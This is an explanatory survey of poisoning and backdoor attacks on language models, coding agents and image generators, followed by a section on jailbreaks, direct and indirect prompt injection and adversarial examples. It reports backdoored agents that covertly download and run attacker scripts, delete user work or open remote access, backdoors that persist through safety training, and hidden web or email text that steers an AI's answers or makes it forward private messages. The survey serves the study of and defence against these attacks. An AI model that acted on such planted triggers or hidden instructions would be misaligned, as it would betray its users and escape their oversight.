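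Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a long run of random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a chatbot useless for anyone whose text contains a particular phrase.

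The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A perplexity of 200 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 200 options. An increase of 50 was enough to make the text visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training.

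A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens in the standard setup and the largest on 260 billion:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0035\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The attack worked about equally well even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text. It probably also helps that a rare trigger, such as a meaningless string, appears nowhere else in the data. Clean text therefore can't contradict what the model learns to write after the trigger, as it could contradict a false date.

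In a further test, they resumed training from a half-trained version of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because learning the behavior takes a certain number of separate updates. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text alone.

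The researchers also tested backdoors in post-training. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and repeated some of the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

These models are small by current standards. Olmo 3, which is far from the largest, has a pretraining dataset of roughly 6 trillion tokens, so 420,000 tokens would be 0.000007% of it. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still work at that scale. Gibberish is also about the simplest behavior an attacker could want, and in the main experiment the researchers measured it before any post-training that might have removed it.

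### A backdoor that runs commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to plant a far more dangerous behavior and test whether it would survive post-training. The researchers built agents with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights that turn a user's request into computer commands. Each agent trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. It then went through three stages of post-training on clean data, the last of which used command-line tasks.

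The planted behavior was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the same command can have a different effect years after pretraining.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. One imitated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The other stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact in ordinary technical writing, such as a note about a routine repair. Plain statements worked much better. With the most effective trigger, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of prompts after training on statements and for 3.2% after training on imitation conversations. The researchers suggest that clean post-training can overwrite a habit of answering in a certain way but leaves a false belief uncorrected. Plain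 statements are also harder to filter out because they don't look like chatbot transcripts.

The choice of trigger also made a large difference. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which almost never occurs by accident, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the company's employees would supply themselves by asking about their own files. This second trigger also worked with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned training data.

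The table shows the results after all post-training for poison written as plain statements. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File path with the company's name | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest agent and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first of the three stages and 92.7% after the last. Before post-training, the success rate was low because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent answers, and learning it made the backdoor usable.

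Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries, and agents trained without poison never did.

The headline figure counts success over 32 tries, so it overstates the risk from a single request. If every prompt had the same 7.9% chance of success on each try, 32 tries would give 92.7%. Because some prompts are easier than others, the true average for a single try is at least 7.9% and could be much higher. Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one success and that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times. This argument is convincing for the file paths, which an employee might mention every day, but less so for the rare string, which the attacker has to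 keep supplying to the agent.

The tests were also simpler than real use. Each was a single request, and it counted as a success if the agent wrote the command. A language model judged that 98.5% of the commands from the file-path tests would have downloaded and run the script.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens takes 100 million tokens, which Hu and colleagues spread over about 500,000 documents. If longer comments survived as often as the short ones Graf and colleagues tested, an attacker would have to post nearly 13 million comments to get that many documents into the data. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried much smaller amounts, down to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used.

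| | Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Hu and colleagues, lowest rate | Hu and colleagues, main rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 2,500 | 500,000 |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 500,000 | 100 million |
| Share of training data | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |
| Largest model, in weights | 13 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Planted behavior | Gibberish | Running a command | Running a command |
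| Time of measurement | After pretraining | After post-training | After post-training |
| Result | Worked at every model size | 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, rare string | 10.5% with the rare string, 92.7% with file paths |

With nearly the same amount of poison, one attack reliably made the model produce gibberish and the other barely worked, so the number of poisoned tokens can't be the only thing that matters. Many different outputs count as gibberish, but a model has to reproduce a particular command exactly, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment it had to do so after three more stages of training. They also tested the low poisoning rates only with the rare string, so the stronger file-path trigger might have worked better at those rates.

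The 1.4% is uncertain because it comes from a single training run and represents about 14 of roughly 1,000 prompts. A run with 20 times as much poison reached 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. Even at the main poisoning rate, the run used for this comparison scored 20.0%, nearly twice the 10.5% average of the three runs with those settings. The backdoor was real, since the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but one run is not enough to estimate its strength.

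The two studies also support different claims about larger models. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, it becomes relatively easier as datasets grow. A developer who moves from 100 billion tokens to 10 trillion would still be vulnerable to the same 250 documents. If the attack needs a fixed share of the data, the attacker must supply more poisoned text as the dataset grows. In the same move, a 0.1% share rises from 100 million tokens to 10 billion.

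Souly and colleagues could tell these claims apart because they held the number of poisoned documents constant while varying the amount of clean data. Hu and colleagues trained all their agents on the same 100 billion tokens, so at the main poisoning rate every agent saw the same number and share of poisoned documents. Their results show that larger agents were more vulnerable to the same poison, but not how much poison an attacker would need for a dataset 100 times as large. Hu and colleagues expect models at the scale of commercial products to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that they couldn't afford to test this.

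### Code assistants that suggest insecure code

In 2021, before coding agents existed, Roei Schuster and colleagues showed that a few specially written files in the training data could make a code-completion tool suggest insecure settings, such as a weak mode of encryption. They could also limit the attack to the files of one company or developer, so that other users would notice nothing.

A security scanner could find the insecure code in those files, so later attacks tried to hide it. *TrojanPuzzle*, by Hojjat Aghakhani and colleagues, left out the most suspicious part of the code. The poisoned files contained many near-copies of an example, each with a different random word that appeared in both the trigger and the code. The model learned from these to copy the word from the trigger into the code. If the trigger later contained the missing dangerous word, the model could complete the insecure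 code, even though no training file had included it.

Hiding the poisoned code made the attack less effective. According to BleepingComputer, the researchers used Python code from 18,310 repositories and added 160 poisoned files for every 80,000 files, or 0.2%. One of the flaws they tested was cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers. After one pass of training, about 30% of the model's suggestions were dangerous when the poisoned code was in plain sight. The rate fell to 19% when the code was in the files' documentation text, which scanners may skip, and to 4% with the puzzle method.

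In CodeBreaker, published in 2024, Shenao Yan and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that it still worked but scanners no longer recognized the flaw. As a result, neither the poisoned files nor the finished model's suggestions looked suspicious.

In all three cases, a successful attack produced a suggestion that the programmer could still reject. An agent that writes and runs code by itself removes that review step. The goal was also subtler than Hu and colleagues' fixed command, because the flaw had to fit the program the user was writing. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a behavior that adapts to each program and still survives post-training.

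Such backdoors can survive some post-training if the attacker trains them into the model directly. Syros and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code normally but vulnerable code when the prompt stated a certain year. The behavior persisted through safety training.

### Poisoned models for coding agents

Many people now download an open model that somebody else has adjusted and run it inside a coding agent. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues for Microsoft (November 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. Three of the same researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which measures how well this type of attack works.

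Syros and colleagues assumed that the attacker takes an open model, trains it further and publishes the result as an improved version. They used versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion weights, small enough to run on a personal computer. They trained the models on about 2,400 recordings of an agent solving programming tasks correctly, plus poisoned recordings. In the poisoned recordings, the agent reads something that contains the trigger, such as a file, and then deletes the user's work, installs a program that reports the user's commands to the attacker, or gives the attacker remote access.

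For every poisoned recording, the researchers added a matching one without the trigger, in which the agent carries on normally. This teaches the model to react to the trigger rather than to the type of file around it.

The attack needed many poisoned recordings. With about 240, or 10% of the number of clean recordings, the backdoor sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training data but never on five unfamiliar software projects. At 25%, or about 600 recordings, it worked on the unfamiliar projects in 33% to 63% of trials, depending on the model and the planted action. At 50%, or about 1,200 recordings, it worked in 84% to 95% of trials. A supplier who controls the whole training run can easily add this many, but a contractor who contributes a few examples could not.

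These results don't contradict Souly and colleagues, because the number and share of poisoned recordings rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects. They do show that around 250 poisoned examples aren't always enough. About 240 had no effect on unfamiliar projects, even though the attacker fully controlled the training.

Qwen3.5 writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in the poisoned recordings the trigger and the attacker's command appear openly in this reasoning. When the researchers left these remarks out, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. A user who reads the agent's reasoning might therefore notice the attack, but many people let agents work unattended. Syros and colleagues also cite other research in which backdoored models produced harmless-looking reasoning.

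The poisoned training made the models worse at ordinary programming, which could have put users off. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks repaired some of the damage without removing the backdoor. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs, fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and then recovered to 40.9%. On a second test, its score rose above the original model's, from 31.0% to 35.6%, while the attack's success rate reached 96.2%. The larger model hardly recovered. Its SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was 47.3% after the clean training. Syros and colleagues say this step restores most or all of the lost ability, but for the larger model this is true only if one excludes tasks that timed out.

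An attacker who publishes a model can't choose which agent software people will run it in. Backdoors trained with recordings from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also worked in two other agents, though less often. In OpenAI's Codex, which issues commands in a different format, the success rate was 37.3% for the smaller model and 63.0% for the larger one. An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one product. When the researchers made the action depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers, the larger model's backdoor worked in 95.0% of trials with the tool present and in none without it. Someone who tested such a model in different software could miss the backdoor even if they used the right trigger.

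Other attackers may not need unusual strings. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security firm AISLE, describes a backdoor triggered by a concept that the model recognizes from many small cues, so there is no fixed phrase to search for. The firm reports planting the same backdoor in five major models, with one small round of further training for each.

Even that much training may be unnecessary. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside the network, could give a capable agent a backdoor. The method requires no retraining, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Because it uses no poisoned data, checking every training document would not reveal the backdoor. Microsoft also found that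 advanced AI agents can detect the unusual weights.

### Planted falsehoods

A model that writes prose can do harm without any code being run, if people believe what it writes. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by Alber and colleagues, simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used training dataset. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, which made the resulting models more likely to produce medically harmful text. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% would be a million tokens, twice the smallest amount that Hu and colleagues tried.

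Alber and colleagues' attack needed no trigger, so any patient or doctor who asked about the topic could receive the false advice. Working without a trigger exposes more people to the error, but also makes it more likely that someone will notice it. Standard tests may still miss the poisoning. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, found that GPT-4o models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data scored about the same on medical benchmarks as those fine-tuned on clean data.

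Graf and colleagues tested a milder form of persuasion, in which planted comments favored one company over a competitor, such as one aircraft maker over another. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights and checked which company each model assigned a higher probability in sentences that praised one of the two. Without poison, the largest model assigned the attacker's choice the higher probability 52.5% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, and to 63.7% when it made up 0.001%.

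Clean post-training removed most of this effect, reducing the increase in the largest model from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The three amounts of poison then produced nearly the same small increases, even though one amount was 100 times another. Little of the original effect may therefore have remained. The smallest model kept more of the bias, at 7.4 points.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, larger agents were more likely to act on the backdoor after post-training. The model sizes in the two experiments overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights, and the post-training data differed, so model size may not explain the difference. The planted behaviors also differed. A general preference for one company affects ordinary answers, which post-training changes directly. A connection between a trigger and a command may never come up in clean post-training, so the model would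 not be trained to unlearn it. If this explanation is right, post-training protects better against planted opinions than against backdoors, but no one has tested both on the same models.

Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and this also affects the two kinds of poison differently. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and from repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning. A faithful rewriter preserves what a text says, including false claims, which look like any other content when written in fluent prose.

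## Poisoned training data and backdoors in image generators

An image generator learns what words mean from captioned pictures, so an attacker can poison its training data with pictures as well as text. The attacker can target the link between a word and what it describes, so that a request for a dog produces a cat. An attacker can also corrupt the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, or the network that makes the picture. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison a version of Stable Diffusion with 1,066 million weights, of which 123 million are in the text encoder and 859 million are in the image network.

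These attacks need different kinds of access. Anyone whose pictures end up in a training dataset can try to change which images the model generates for a word. The strongest attacks on the network itself require the attacker to train the model and then persuade other people to download it.

### How Nightshade disguises a picture

Nightshade is a program that artists can run on their pictures before posting them online. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) first tried a cruder method, pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They trained a small diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned pictures. With 500 mislabeled pictures per concept, human raters judged 82% of the images it generated wrong, and with 1,000 they judged 98% wrong. But a filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of the mislabeled ones.

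Nightshade avoids the mismatch. Most diffusion generators compress each picture into a smaller grid of numbers and train on the grid, and two pictures that look the same to a person can have quite different grids. The program takes a real photograph of a dog, $x$, and a generated picture of a cat, $x^a$. It then looks for a change $\delta$ to the photograph that minimizes

$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x^a)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\max(v(\delta) - p,\ 0)$$

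where $F$ is the compression step, $v(\delta)$ estimates how visible the change is to people, $p$ is a limit on visibility and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. The researchers set $p$ at 0.07. Below that limit the second term is zero, and the program only has to bring the dog's grid closer to the cat's. The caption still truthfully describes a dog. *The Alignment Illusion (2025)* classes this as a clean-label attack, because the picture and its text still agree. The model, however, trains on a cat-like grid with the word "dog" attached.

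Each altered picture also influences the model more than an ordinary one does. Real photographs of dogs vary in breed, setting and caption, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. Nightshade's cats are all typical ones made by an image generator, so the altered pictures push the model in the same direction.

### How many pictures it takes

LAION-Aesthetic, a training dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, has few pictures for most words. Shan and colleagues found that over 92% of the nouns in its captions each appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the total. An attacker who wants to change what a model draws for one word has to compete only with the pictures for that word and closely related words.

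The researchers attacked the small model and three larger ones, including Stable Diffusion XL. About 50 altered pictures made 70% to 80% of the generated images wrong, and 200 made more than 84% wrong. An image counted as wrong if it failed to show the requested concept, whether or not it showed the attacker's substitute. Clean models failed the same test up to 8% of the time.

The three larger models had already finished their main training when the researchers updated them with 100,000 new pictures and mixed in the altered ones. The paper estimates that 0.1% of pictures are associated with "dog." That would be about 100 of the new pictures, so 200 altered ones would outnumber them two to one. Developers update models this way, but the result doesn't show that 200 pictures could change how a model depicts "dog" if it trains on 600 million from the start.

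The researchers' test of the small model with varying amounts of clean data is a better guide to that case. The number of altered pictures needed for 90% success rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging 2% of that number. In LAION-Aesthetic, 2% would be about 1,400 pictures for "alien," 12,500 for "dragon" and nearly 400,000 for "portrait." A group of artists might manage the first two if they agreed on a target. These figures are extrapolated from a model trained on a million pictures, and nobody has checked them at full scale.

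The damage spreads to related words, so a user can't avoid a poisoned "dog" by asking for a "puppy". With 200 altered pictures, 96% of the results for the targeted concept were wrong on average. The figure was 94% for the five concepts closest in meaning, 79% for the next 13 and 36% for another 52. For the remaining concepts it was 5%, no worse than in a clean model. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, but not those in the style of Van Gogh.

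Poisoning many concepts at once damaged the whole model. After Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 altered pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL produced noticeably worse pictures even for unrelated prompts. They call this "a moderate number" of attacks, but it comes to 25,000 altered pictures, or a fifth of the data if they added these to the usual 100,000 clean ones.

### Is poisoning in self-defense an attack?

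Shan and colleagues offer Nightshade to artists as a deterrent to unlicensed training. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, but developers can ignore the request, and the artist has no reliable way to find out. Nightshade alters pictures so that training on them can damage the model. On this view, artists who use it attack nobody, because they alter only their own work and a developer who respects the request never trains on it. A developer who learned to detect the altered pictures would presumably leave them out, which is what the artist wanted. The program had 250,000 downloads in its first five days.

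Nightshade can be considered an attack because it fits the definition of poisoning and affects people who took nothing from the artist. Glaze, an earlier tool, interferes with someone who trains a personal copy of a model on one artist's work, whereas Nightshade changes the base model for all its users. Shan and colleagues suggest that companies could coordinate on poisoning shared terms such as "mermaid," which no studio owns. A developer acting in good faith might also collect an altered picture from a site that reposted it without the artist's notice. The method works just as well for sabotaging a competitor.

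Nightshade is technically a poisoning attack, and developers have to filter for it as they would any other. Whether an artist is justified in using it is a separate question. The case for using it is strongest when the developer knowingly ignored an artist's refusal, and it weakens as the damage spreads to other people.

### Detecting and removing the changes

General-purpose filters did poorly in Shan and colleagues' own tests. A filter that discarded pictures with unusually high training error missed more than half of the altered pictures, and it reduced the attack's success rate by less than 5%. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one hardly helped either, because the captioning model usually still labeled the altered dog pictures as dogs.

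Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the artists' tools themselves to produce examples and trained a detector on them. It caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models (2025)* explains how it works. A neural network ignores what the picture shows and estimates only the pattern that a protection tool may have added. If this estimate is varied enough, as measured by its entropy, the program flags the picture and subtracts the pattern:

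$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

Subtracting the protection from a picture weakens the argument that detection would give artists what they want, because a developer can now clean the picture and train on it anyway. The University of Cambridge warns in a statement that artists who use such tools are still at risk. The tools' popularity also helps detection. Glaze and Nightshade have more than 8.8 million downloads between them, according to LightShed's project page, and anyone who wants to train a detector can download them too.

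Removing the protection may not even require a special program. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) simply asked ordinary image-editing models to remove noise from protected pictures. This defeated six kinds of protection, and in a user study it beat LightShed at removing the protection added by Mist, a tool similar to Glaze. Their case studies did not include Nightshade, and running a large model on hundreds of millions of pictures would cost far more than cleaning the 20 or so that someone needs to imitate one artist. Still, as Pleimling and colleagues point out, removal methods can improve after an artist puts a picture online, and the artist can't then strengthen its protection.

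Attackers can also exploit the machine-written captions that many developers now train on. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studies pictures altered to make the developer's own captioning model describe the wrong thing, which adds false captions to the training data.

### Logos that nobody asked for

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model will learn an object that keeps appearing in its training pictures, even if no caption mentions it. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion XL on scenes that all contained the same toy, and the toy then appeared in every picture they generated, including one of a campfire. Similar repetition may explain why Stable Diffusion copied furnished rooms from online shops.

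In the attack, a company blends its logo into the pictures of a high-quality dataset, for example on a backpack or a wall, and shares the dataset online. People who train their own models on it get the logo in their pictures without asking for it. This is poisoning without a backdoor, because there is no trigger. The researchers also tried two versions with triggers, one using a common phrase that people add to prompts to get better quality and the other using the word "backpack."

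| Share of training pictures with the logo | Results with the logo, no trigger | Results with the logo, quality phrase | Results with the logo, "backpack" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | Not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

A trigger greatly reduces the number of pictures the attacker has to alter, because the pictures with the logo no longer have to outweigh every clean picture in the dataset. Without a trigger, the attacker has to alter a large part of the dataset, which is feasible for someone who supplies the whole collection but not for someone who posts pictures and hopes that a crawler finds them.

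Reviewers who looked at one picture at a time rarely noticed the logos. OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected the altered pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected clean ones, but it could detect the repeated logo when given several pictures together. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's output, the second model's pictures also contained the logo.

Other attackers want the model to produce one particular picture. Jang and colleagues describe SilentBadDiffusion, a 2024 attack by Haonan Wang and colleagues that scatters pieces of a copyrighted picture across many training examples. The model then reassembles the picture when given the right prompt. For this attack, too, the attacker needs access only to the training data.

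### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker who trains the model has more control. In RickRolling, an attack on the text encoder, the trigger can be a special character in the prompt, such as a foreign letter that looks like an ordinary one. Users are unlikely to type it by accident, but they might copy it in a prompt someone else shared. Other attacks retrain the whole image network, and VillanDiffusion changes both the text encoder and the image network.

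BadBlocks, an attack by Wu, Pan and colleagues, changes only 18 million of the model's 1,066 million weights (1.7%), in the part of the image network that builds the picture back up to full size. When the trigger appeared, three models produced the attacker's chosen picture at least 99.8% of the time, and the quality of their other pictures hardly changed. One pass over 20,000 training examples took 1.4 hours on a single professional graphics card, compared with 7.5 hours for an attack that retrains the whole image network. BadBlocks also ran on consumer cards.

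BadBlocks changes so little of the network that the backdoor is also harder to find. One detector examines the network's attention maps, which show how strongly each word in the prompt influences each part of the picture. A trigger tends to make the maps for different words look alike. The detector averages maps from the whole network, most of which BadBlocks leaves unchanged, so the normal maps hide the abnormal ones. For five triggers, the detection rate was 94% to 98% with the original RickRolling attack and 8% to 11% after the researchers combined it with BadBlocks.

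The attacker's picture lost quality if fewer than 10% of the training examples were poisoned. Poisoning at least 10% is easy for an attacker who controls the training, but would be hard for one who can only publish pictures.

### Poisoning the model that connects words and pictures

Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, so an attacker could poison CLIP's training data instead of the image generator's.

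Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, poisoned training data using captions alone. They trained CLIP models from scratch on a million captioned pictures and chose 24 pictures for the models to misclassify. They paired each one with false captions that described the wrong object in a typical setting, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen. With 35 false captions per picture, the attack caused 23 of the 24 to be misclassified, compared with 15 using an earlier method. Adding more captions brought little improvement.

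The figure of 35 applies to one picture, not to a word. Someone could use the attack to make a search engine return a certain photograph for the wrong query, but it would not make an image generator draw cats when asked for dogs. Yao and colleagues tested a model poisoned in this way with CLIPDraw, a program that makes drawings with CLIP's guidance, and a request for a cat still produced something that scored as a cat. With a separate backdoor, the drawing scored as a boat when the request also contained the trigger. The researchers tried only one request in this older program and did not test a diffusion model. Image generators usually reuse a text encoder already trained by someone else, so the attacker would have to poison the encoder's data before that training.

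### Is a fixed number of pictures enough?

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. No one appears to have run the equivalent experiment on image generators, holding the number of poisoned images constant while varying the size of the model and its clean dataset.

To poison a concept, Nightshade needed altered pictures equal to a roughly constant share of the clean pictures related to that concept. The number of altered pictures therefore grew with the dataset, unlike the number of poisoned examples in the language-model backdoor. The two results are compatible because the backdoor used a rare trigger that clean text never contradicts, whereas every clean picture of a dog counteracts an attempt to poison the concept "dog".

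Research on CLIP is less clear. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that very few examples can make a model misclassify one chosen picture, and later studies tried the same kind of attack on other datasets:

| Study | Poisoned examples per chosen picture | Size of dataset | Share of dataset | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Terzis | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% |
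| Carlini and Terzis | 15 | 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 400 million | 0.00025% | 60% |
| Yao and colleagues | 35 | 1 million | 0.0035% | 96% |

Carlini and Terzis write that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison, yet their attack on it succeeded half as often with five times as many poisoned examples. The dataset's size may not be the reason. Yao and colleagues used a million pictures from each of two sources, and their attacks were generally less effective on the source Carlini and Terzis had used for their larger dataset, which they attribute to its noisier captions. The attack on 400 million pictures was harder for a different reason: the attackers could replace pictures but not captions. The figure of 1,000 is just the number they tried.

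The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs also varies. With 3 million training pictures, Carlini and Terzis needed about 300 for a 50% success rate, while *CleanCLIP (2023)* reports 95% with 75. When Yao and colleagues enlarged the dataset but kept the poisoned share constant, the success rate rose quickly and then leveled off. If only the share mattered, the rate should have stayed flat, so the number of poisoned examples also matters, at least when it is small.

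None of these tests isolated the effect of an image generator's size. Jang and colleagues came closest by trying their logo attack on three models with between about 1 billion and 12 billion weights. When every training picture contained a logo, the logo appeared in 28% of the results from Stable Diffusion v1.5, 45% from Stable Diffusion XL and 24% from FLUX, the largest. The researchers warn against comparing these figures because the models also differ in design and resolution. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues also trained several generators, but theirs differ in the same ways. A rare trigger might well need only a fixed number of poisoned pictures regardless of the generator's size, as in language models, but nobody seems to have tested this.

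## Manipulating a model's output through its input

Output manipulation requires no access to training data or weights. The attacker only needs to control part of the model's input during use, such as a prompt, a web page or a photograph. If $f$ is the model, $u$ the user's request and $d$ everything else the product feeds into the model, the output is $f(u, d)$. Output manipulation changes only $u$ or $d$, while poisoning changes $f$. A backdoor combines a changed $f$ with a trigger in the input.

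In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes $u$, usually to get something the developer trained the model to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes this from "direct" prompt injection, in which a user tries to override instructions from the system or its developer. For example, a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund rules is using direct prompt injection, even if the answer harms only the shop.

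In indirect prompt injection, a third party writes part of $d$. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that requests a month of internal messages. When the user asks an agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing which owners use an agent. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results and support tickets as other possible carriers.

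An adversarial example is an input with a small, calculated change that makes a model go wrong, often one too small for people to see. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a simple recipe for pictures:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ measures the model's error in labeling picture $x$, whose correct label is $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the error, and the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that does. With $\epsilon$ at 0.007, a classifier that had labeled a picture a panda with 57.7% confidence labeled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if the effects add up, changing every value by 0.007 does as much as changing about 1,000 values by a whole unit each.

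The term "adversarial example" describes how someone made an input, so it applies whether a user or a third party supplies it. A user can jailbreak a model with a specially altered picture, and a third party can leave such a picture on a website for an agent to find.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A fetched web page $d$ joins the system prompt $s$ and the user's request $u$ in a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts each token of its answer from all of it:

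$$p(t_n \mid s, u, d, t_1, \ldots, t_{n-1})$$

Special tokens mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user and the user priority over the page. But this priority is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the formula prevents a sentence in $d$ from influencing the answer just as a sentence in $u$ does.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text separately, so the database never runs the text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that language models have no equivalent separation.

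Training a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's message would make it much less useful. A programmer may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on its web page, which a third party wrote. The agent has to follow those steps but reject an extra one that sends the programmer's passwords to a stranger. To tell them apart, it has to judge what the user would want, and it can get this wrong.

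This explains indirect injection better than it does the other attacks. A jailbreak comes from a user who is allowed to give instructions, so the model has to identify which ones the developer's rules forbid. The altered panda image contains a pattern that the classifier misreads, not an instruction.

### From a web page to a recommendation

In December 2024 the *Guardian* gave ChatGPT's search tool a fake product page for a camera and asked whether the camera was worth buying. With an ordinary version of the page, ChatGPT gave a positive but balanced assessment. When the page contained hidden instructions to give a favorable review, the assessment was entirely positive, even if the page included negative reviews.

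To carry out the attack, the site's owner adds text that visitors can't see, such as text in the same color as the background. When a user asks about the camera, the product fetches the page and extracts its text. The extraction discards the colors, so the hidden sentences reach the model looking like all the others and influence its answer. The user gets a fluent recommendation and sees nothing wrong when they open the page to check it.

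A page can also mislead a model without giving any instructions. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a joke page ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. The page probably succeeded partly because no other page covered the subject. A filter for hidden commands would not catch such a page, because the false claim is ordinary text.

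### Planted documents

Many organizations connect a model to a store of documents, such as manuals or an internal encyclopedia. When someone asks a question, a search program converts the question $q$ and each document $d$ into lists of numbers and scores how well they match:

$$\text{score}(q, d) = E(q) \cdot E(d)$$

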